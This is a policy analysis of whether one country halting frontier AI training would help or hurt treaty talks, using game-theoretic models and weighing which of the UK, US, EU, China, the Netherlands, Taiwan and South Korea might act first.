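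Payments can also reward companies for stopping early. When Germany decided to close its coal-fired power stations, it held auctions in which owners bid for payments to shut down, and it lowered the maximum price over time. An owner who waited risked getting less, or nothing. AI companies could bid in the same way to give up training. But there are so few of them that they might all ask for the maximum. A company close to superintelligence might also refuse any price a government could afford.

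Companies might also feel pressured to accept a voluntary offer. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes this point about proposals for the government to acquire shares in AI companies. Because officials control contracts, permits and competition cases, a company might accept bad terms to avoid trouble in those areas. A published formula that applied to every company would reduce this risk.

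Paying the researchers could be cheaper. In the 1990s the United States and its partners funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies $1 million a year to work on safety or medicine would cost $5 billion a year. Some earn far more and might still leave for a country without a ban. Companies could also hire replacements, so the payments would be useful only alongside a law that stopped the work.

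## Whether acting first helps or hurts in treaty negotiations

A government that has stopped its own AI companies still has to persuade other governments to stop theirs. Supporters of acting first think a national halt makes this easier because it shows that the government means what it says. Critics think it gives away the main concession the government could have offered in return. Political scientists and economists have studied both effects for decades, mostly in relation to weapons and pollution.

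### How a halt could help the talks

Any government can say that it wants a treaty, so others look for evidence that it is sincere. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer for going back on its word, for example by making a promise that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs when it accepts a loss immediately, whatever happens later. Fearon was writing about threats, but the same logic applies to restraint. A ban with prison sentences mostly ties hands, because a later government would have to get it repealed. Destroying a finished model sinks costs, because the model is lost whether or not a treaty follows.

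A national law is a convincing signal only if an insincere government wouldn't pass it. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore a weak signal, since no known training run has reached it. A pause at 10²⁵ FLOP would be much stronger, because a government that only wanted to win the race would be unlikely to stop its own leading companies.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals who distrust each other to make concessions gradually. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond, without demanding a particular reply. It keeps enough strength to defend itself and continues with small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side does respond, the steps get bigger. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the US would not test nuclear weapons in the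 atmosphere as long as others didn't. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban within two months, though talks were already under way when Kennedy spoke.

With AI, the US might begin by letting Chinese inspectors into one large data centre for a month. It could then pause training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months, and lower the limit to 10²⁵ if China did something comparable.

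A treaty also has to satisfy people at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam describes negotiation as two simultaneous games, one between governments and one between each government and its own legislators, companies and voters. A national ban would settle part of the domestic negotiation in advance. The US can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate supports it, so a president who had already got a ban through Congress could more credibly promise ratification.

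Companies subject to a national ban would also have a reason to want a treaty, because it would put the same limits on their foreign competitors. Something like this happened with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978. American manufacturers feared further national rules that their foreign rivals would escape, and in 1986 they supported international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later.

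A country that had enforced a ban for a year could also offer negotiators definitions tested in its courts and inspection methods that companies had tried to evade. Even a country with little frontier AI could contribute these.

### How a halt could weaken a negotiator

Suppose China values an American pause at 10 points and keeping American inspectors out of its data centres at 6. If the US offers to pause in exchange for inspections, China gains 4 points by accepting. But if the US has already paused permanently, China has its 10 points anyway and would only lose 6 by letting the inspectors in. The US would have to offer something else, such as looser export controls.

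Putnam's analysis suggests that acting first could also weaken a country's bargaining position. Negotiators often use opposition at home to get better terms, by insisting their legislature will accept nothing less. An American president couldn't make that claim about a pause Congress had already passed unconditionally.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. If a house buyer can prove that she cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller must accept it or lose the sale, which gives her leverage. An unconditional halt provides no such leverage, because the country restrains itself whatever the other side does. Schelling's reasoning therefore supports a halt with a reciprocity clause.

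The best-known warning about acting first comes from environmental economics. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, examined what happens when one country cuts its pollution by more than its own interest requires. Suppose two countries share the damage, each extra tonne does more harm than the last, and the second country does what is best for itself. After the first country's cut, each extra tonne the second emits does it less harm, so it pollutes more. With simple assumptions, a cut of 10 tonnes might lead the second country to emit 5 more, leaving a net reduction of only 5.

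Hoel found that if the countries later negotiate, the first country's early cut can leave total pollution higher than if that country had waited. The cut makes the second country better off without a deal, so the second country can hold out for better terms.

Air pollution is an imperfect comparison for AI. Cleaner air in one country makes another country's smoke less harmful, but an American halt wouldn't make a reckless Chinese project safe, because one uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe. A halt might still make Chinese leaders feel less need to stop their own companies, if they thought those companies could now work more slowly and safely.

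Brandt (2013) reached a more hopeful result with a model in which a credible cut in pollution is evidence that the government making it expects pollution to do great harm. In response, other countries cut more themselves, so total pollution falls. This could fit AI quite well, because American companies have the most advanced unreleased models. If the US government suddenly stopped these companies, Chinese officials might conclude that it had seen something alarming. But governments can also distort what they do before talks to get a better deal, so Chinese officials might suspect a trick.

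Trade also makes it harder to predict how other countries will respond when one acts first. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free-riding, the movement of polluting industry across borders, and the effect of changes in income. These effects can oppose each other, so the other country might pollute more or less. Similarly, if one country halted AI development, researchers and investment could move abroad, but a rival could also feel secure enough to spend more on safety.

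*International Pollution Problems* (Zagonari, 1998) points out that Hoel's framework is static, so it leaves out what countries do after they see each other's response. A country that can reverse its halt is in a better position than the country in Hoel's framework.

### Three games between two countries

A simple model shows when a binding halt by one country would lead another to follow. Suppose the United States and China can each race to build superintelligence or halt. Each scores a world it dominates at 100, a world neither dominates at 60, a world its rival dominates at 20 and a catastrophe at zero. If both halt, there is no catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, so each country's average score is 60 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

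Only the risks differ between the three games below. In each table, the American score comes first and the Chinese score second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is fairly safe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do.

| **Prisoner's dilemma** | **China halts** | **China races** |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

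If the US halts for good, China scores 60 by halting and 90 by racing, so it races. China would have raced anyway, so the American halt only lowers the US score from 48 to 18.

In an assurance game, which Carlsmith calls a stag hunt, each country wants to halt if the other will. Suppose the risk is 50% if one country races and 60% if both do.

| **Assurance game** | **China halts** | **China races** |
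|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

If China expects the US to race, it races too, because its payoff is 24 if it races and only 10 if it halts. A binding US halt makes halting China's best choice, since its payoff is then 60 if it halts and 50 if it races. Both countries end up much better off than if they had both raced.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the risk would be 20% if one country raced alone but 80% if both raced, because competition would make them careless.

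| **Chicken** | **China halts** | **China races** |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 16 | 12, 12 |

Here an American halt makes things worse. If China expects the US to race, it does best to halt, scoring 16 instead of the 12 it would get by racing. Once the US has bound itself to halt, China no longer has that reason to halt and can score 80 by racing.

An unconditional US halt therefore leads China to halt only in the assurance game. A US promise to do whatever China does could work in more of the games. If China believed it, China would be choosing between 60 points for a joint halt and 48, 24 or 12 for a joint race, depending on the game. But in chicken, China would have reason to doubt that the US would match a decision to race, because the US would score 16 by halting and only 12 by racing too.

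### How beliefs about danger change the game

With these scores, China would follow an American halt only if it thought racing alone carried more than a 40% risk of catastrophe, because at exactly 40%, racing alone is worth 60, the same as halting together. The threshold depends on how much China minds sharing power. If it scored a shared world at 80 instead of 60, a risk above 20% would be enough.

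China's response depends on what its own leaders believe about the risk. Even if American officials were certain that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and therefore saw an assurance game, Chinese leaders who thought the risk was 10% would still race. In that case, persuading them of the danger could do more for a treaty than halting first, unless the halt itself persuaded them.

Governments should readily want a joint halt if they all share the view in Browne's RUSI commentary that no state gains from an uncontrollable technology, but fear alone doesn't guarantee that a country will stay out of a race that another has begun. Suppose the risk is 90% with one country racing and 95% with two, and that joining the race scores 3 points while staying out scores 2. A frightened government might still join. If its entry would instead raise the risk to 99%, joining would score only 0.6, and it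 would do better to stay out.

At the other extreme, a government that sees little danger and expects great benefits from AI may prefer that both sides race rather than both halt. Going first can't produce a treaty with such a government, because there is no deal it wants.

### What China and the United States have said

No country has imposed a binding halt on frontier AI, so nobody has seen how other countries would respond to one. The evidence is mostly statements. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. That May, when an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause AI, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

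Chinese officials reacted coldly when Amodei called in September 2026 for AI development to slow. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The same report says Trump dismissed the calls as exaggerated concerns from "very negative forces".

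This is weak evidence about how China would respond to an actual halt, because Amodei runs a company, was not proposing to stop training, and wanted tighter controls on chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei was trying to slow China down while accepting that pacing would eventually need its cooperation. By Fearon's test, Chinese officials can learn nothing about American sincerity from export controls, because a US government that wanted only to stay ahead would restrict chip exports too. They could learn more from a halt on American training, but they might not trust it if tighter controls came in the same week.

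Xi Jinping sounded more cooperative when he visited Washington later that month. He said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

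The White House said that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. Negotiators for a ban on superintelligence would need to clear up this small discrepancy early.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

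Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict it because of "one concern or another" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He was speaking about restrictions in general, so American chip controls can't fully explain his view. But he is an adviser, so his remarks don't commit the government.

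Taken at face value, these statements fit a prisoner's dilemma better than an assurance game. Leaders on both sides talk about shared dangers but stress what they would lose by slowing down. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that this makes it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together. But a government that secretly wanted a deal would also have reason to sound reluctant before negotiations.

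Simulations offer a little more evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, participants act as governments and companies. The organisers' review of 43 games over four years found that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. The exercise wasn't designed to test a binding halt by one country. Prisoner's dilemma experiments come closer. When one player moves first and cooperates, many second players cooperate too, even though they could earn more by defecting. But the players are usually students playing for small sums, and a leader who fears losing a war may be less generous.

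### When the leader halts and when a follower does

The effect of a halt also depends on the country's place in the race. Scher and colleagues say that developers who fear a catastrophe but keep racing are stuck in a collective action problem. They cite a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In this model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, *s* is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they would be just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if they think that would be as bad as a disaster.

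If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team could win by cutting corners, and would prefer that to losing.

Suppose three countries have capabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The table shows what happens if one of them drops out.

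| **Country that halts** | **Lead of the front-runner** | **Chance of disaster** |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.3 | 40% |
| **The leader** | 0.1 | 80% |
| **The second** | 0.4 | 20% |
| **The third** | 0.3 | 40% |

If the leader halts, the danger doubles, because the two countries still racing are closely matched. A halt by the second country halves the danger, because the leader can then be more careful. But enmity between the countries matters as much as the size of the lead. If better relations lowered enmity (*e*) to 0.3, the original leader would choose full safety even if no country halted.

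The model leaves out much of the case for a halt, since in the model nobody learns anything from a delay or signs a treaty, and somebody always builds the AI. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, so inspections that reveal this could increase the danger. Treaty inspectors could reduce this problem by checking only whether training had stopped, without reporting how good each country's AI models were.

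An American halt would be the most valuable concession any country could make in negotiations, so the US would lose the most bargaining power by halting first. A Chinese halt would remove the main reason American officials give for racing, but China would give up the chance to overtake the US. Britain would lose little bargaining power by halting because it has little frontier development to trade, but Chinese and American leaders might not find its halt very persuasive for the same reason.

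If the leading country halts, the countries behind it might also slow down, to the extent that they copy its models. *America First*, an essay on Substack, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. If the share is large, China would gain less from racing alone, which would make the situation more like an assurance game.

### Halts that a government can undo

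A country that halts first keeps more bargaining power if the halt is reversible. In the earlier example, China would still have a reason to admit inspectors if the American pause would otherwise end. If Congress must renew a pause on training, negotiators can offer to extend it. They lose that kind of leverage if existing models are destroyed, because they can't undo the destruction.

Destroying a model would mean giving up an expensive asset, which could make a country's commitment more convincing, but a rival might still doubt it. The engineers would still know how to train another model, and foreign inspectors couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Destroying chips would be easier to observe and harder to reverse, but if the rival kept racing, the country would have fewer chips to catch up with.

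A compromise would be to disconnect the chips and store them under seal, with foreign inspectors watching. Suppose it took three months to reinstall them. If the US broke the seals, China would have three months' warning before American training resumed. If China started racing instead and the US had a six-month lead, American companies could restart before China caught up, as long as the US noticed within three months. With a lead of less than three months, the US couldn't restart in time even if it noticed immediately.

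## Which country could act first

All of these negotiating strategies need a country willing to halt first. Four tests help to judge which country that might be: how much political support a ban has, whether its supporters have a workable route to making it law, what the country would give up, and how much its ban would change.

Different countries usually do best on the last two tests. Britain would lose little from a ban but would hardly delay superintelligence, while the United States would lose far more but delay it much longer. The Netherlands and Taiwan are partial exceptions, because their export restrictions can affect AI companies everywhere.

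### Support for a ban in the British Parliament

In December 2024 ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament. Sixteen months later, about three policy advisers had persuaded 125 MPs and peers from several parties to sign its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment that recommends giving the group more money.

People who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but they call only for the binding regulation of powerful AI that the government had already promised, not for a ban.

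A letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban, because its signatories asked him to back Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. That is impressive for a bill introduced three days earlier, but it is only about one in 20 members of the two houses.

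Some supporters also want Britain to build more AI. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that the country relies completely on American and Chinese models (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She wants serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. A government could satisfy many people with similar views without banning anything.

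### What peers and ministers have said

On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. His best precedent was the 14-day limit on research using human embryos, which the Warnock committee proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

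This is good evidence that Britain can set an example. But the limit was easy to accept because no scientist could reach it at the time, whereas AI companies are already automating their research.

Other peers doubted that a moratorium was practical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Trump would probably obstruct it. Instead, she wanted Britain to act alone by making companies report and audit their work. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked the government to consider giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test companies' models.

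The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not commit the government to a moratorium or a new law. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Ministers have since sounded more worried, but they still want Britain to build advanced AI. In July a minister told the Lords about a planned "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the AI minister told Parliament that no country could address the risks alone, but that Britain should develop the most advanced AI rather than watch others do it (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Two weeks later he wrote to a Commons committee that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026). In October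 the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

### Where Sobel's bill stands

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law but doesn't guarantee any time to debate it. The Commons considers such bills on a few Fridays a year, and if one hasn't been debated, a single MP can block it by shouting "object". MPs often propose them just to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes.

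The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Six days later Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, was due to lead a debate on advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described this as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which suggests that MPs hadn't debated the bill on the 13th. The bill will lapse if Parliament doesn't pass it before the end of the session.

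Sobel's bill could still succeed if the government gave it parliamentary time. In the 1960s Parliament abolished hanging for murder and legalised most abortions through private members' bills, and both passed because ministers found time for them. But Burnham's government has said that Sobel's bill is the wrong approach.

Supporters could instead amend a government bill. Sobel has urged the Lords to add his kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass. But an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill. A power to shut down data centres in an emergency fits a cybersecurity bill fairly well, while a ban on AI research probably doesn't.

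Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) for a broad AI law and a single regulator. A new regulator could later enforce a ban. The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

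Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

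None of these would ban superintelligence or stop a training run. But the first could support a ban, because a developer that doesn't know how to control a superintelligence can't promise to step in when it goes wrong.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first. ControlAI wants national laws first, followed by international agreement. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner. If he waits for the summit, Britain probably won't have a law before 2028.

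The compact also needs support from both the United States and China because the G20 works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. If the talks failed, Burnham would have to decide whether Britain should legislate alone after all.

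### The United States after the midterm elections

Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January 2027, so Casar will have a better chance of getting hearings and votes on his bill. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto this one. Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, a federal ban is unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029.

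Supporters are already preparing for that election. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Democratic presidential candidates. Other Democrats are more cautious. Fortune reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, has announced a plan to regulate AI and California's Gavin Newsom has ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies. There is some interest on the right too. In September, Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

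Polls suggest that the public is more open to a ban than Congress is, but the results depend on the question. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was provably safe and controllable. That total doesn't show how many would support the permanent ban in the US bill. In Britain, YouGov polled about 2,300 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

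Both organisations campaign for a ban. Neither result shows what people would think if China carried on, or how much they would care about the issue when they voted. In 2013, when about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, a bill to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

A president could act much faster than Congress, as Trump's officials did with the export controls on Anthropic's models. A serious AI accident might persuade Trump to restrict training too, but a later president could reverse that just as quickly.

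### What China could do by decree

China's leaders can restrict an industry without winning a vote in a competitive parliament. In 2021 they banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. The same year, they limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week, and the rule took effect two days after officials announced it.

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer precedent, because miners, like AI developers, use large numbers of specialised computers and a lot of electricity. China had nearly half of the world's mining power when the crackdown began in May 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found almost none there in July, but about a fifth of the world's total in September, because some miners had carried on in secret. Others had moved to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States, and worldwide mining recovered by the end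 of the year. A Chinese ban on AI training could also start quickly, but it might push some of the work underground or abroad.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This shows that officials can define particular AI technologies and set up a licensing system for them. But the controls would not limit what companies build within China. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

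There is less evidence that China wants to halt superintelligence. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at a conference in Shanghai. But in 2025 his government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet that target with ordinary AI while banning superintelligence, but officials have shown little sign of planning such a ban.

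A Chinese halt wouldn't directly slow the American companies that are ahead, though it would weaken their case for racing.

### The European Union

The EU has a head start because its AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires the European Commission to review the list of bans every year. Legislators could add superintelligence to that list. They would also need to narrow the Act's exemption for research, or a company could legally build a superintelligence as long as it didn't sell or use it.

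Changing the Act would need the European Parliament's approval and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and they could block a ban with any fourth country's support. ControlAI is now campaigning in Germany. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's existing rules, which suggests it was more worried about burdening companies than about doing too little.

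The EU would give up slightly more than Britain, mainly the chance for companies such as France's Mistral to catch up. A ban on development within its borders would do little to delay superintelligence. But the EU could also bar any company building superintelligence elsewhere from selling AI to its 450 million people. American companies would then have to choose between that research and the European market. If they chose the research, Europeans would lose access to those companies' products.

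### Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines

Dutch influence over AI comes from ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. In 2023 a minister required export licences for some older machines as well, without a new act of parliament. A government worried about superintelligence could use the same power to block sales to other countries, or to stop ASML from servicing the machines they already have.

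However, Dutch ministers imposed the existing controls under American pressure, and they would have to resist American pressure in order to cut off supplies to factories that make chips for American companies. They have also faced retaliation for intervening in the chip industry. In September 2025 they issued an order giving themselves powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, several carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

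Taiwan could slow AI sooner by restricting TSMC's chip exports. But it relies on the United States for weapons and on chips for much of its income. It has rarely used chips to put pressure on other countries, and when it restricted chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 over a diplomatic dispute, it suspended the restrictions within days.

South Korea has less control by itself. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, but the American company Micron makes it too. The South Korean government also wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, so it has little interest in a halt.

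Cutting off supplies would also work slowly. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise double every year, then after one year without new chips companies would have half as much as they had expected, and after two years a quarter.

The three countries could take the less drastic step of selling only to buyers who accept inspections or chips that report their location. That wouldn't halt AI, but it would help the United States and China check on each other and would be easier for both to accept, so it could do more for a treaty than a ban on development in any of the three countries.

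### How the candidates compare

| | **Political support** | **Route to a ban** | **What it would give up** | **What its ban would change** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Over 70 lawmakers, but not the government | Easy with government support | Little | Little, unless others follow |
| **European Union** | Little so far | Slow, and a few countries could block it | Fairly little | Little directly; more through its market |
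| **United States** | Progressives, but not the president | Hard before 2029, except by presidential order | A great deal | The most |
| **China** | Little sign of any | Very fast if leaders want it | Its chance to overtake the US | Could remove the main American objection |
| **Netherlands** | Little sign of any | Fast for export controls | ASML's sales and American goodwill | Little from a ban; a lot from export controls |
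| **Taiwan** | Little sign of any | Fast for export controls | Much of its income and perhaps its security | Little from a ban; a lot from export controls |
| **South Korea** | Little sign of any | Fast for export controls | Much of its export income | Little from a ban; some from export controls |

Britain is probably the likeliest to pass a ban first, mainly because a prime minister who wanted one and had a majority could get it through Parliament. But a campaign elsewhere could still do more to delay superintelligence. Suppose a British campaign has a 10% chance of winning a ban that delays superintelligence by one week, and an American campaign has a 1% chance of winning one that delays it by 26 weeks. The average delay is 0.1 weeks from the British campaign and 0.26 weeks from the American one. For the British campaign to do as well, a British ban would have to raise the chance of an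 American ban by about six percentage points. A smaller increase would be enough if campaigning in London were much cheaper.

A British ban would become much more likely if Burnham gave Sobel's bill government time, or turned his principle of human control into a legal limit on AI that improves itself. If the G20 talks failed and he still refused to legislate, the EU might become more likely than Britain to act first.

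The United States would seem more likely to act first if several Republican senators backed the Sanders–Casar bill, or if a leading presidential candidate adopted it. A poll that found majority support for a ban even if China kept developing superintelligence would also be stronger evidence than existing polls. China would seem more likely to act first if it limited training at home or let foreign inspectors into a large data centre. The Netherlands would seem more likely to do so if a Dutch minister refused an export licence because of the danger of superintelligence.
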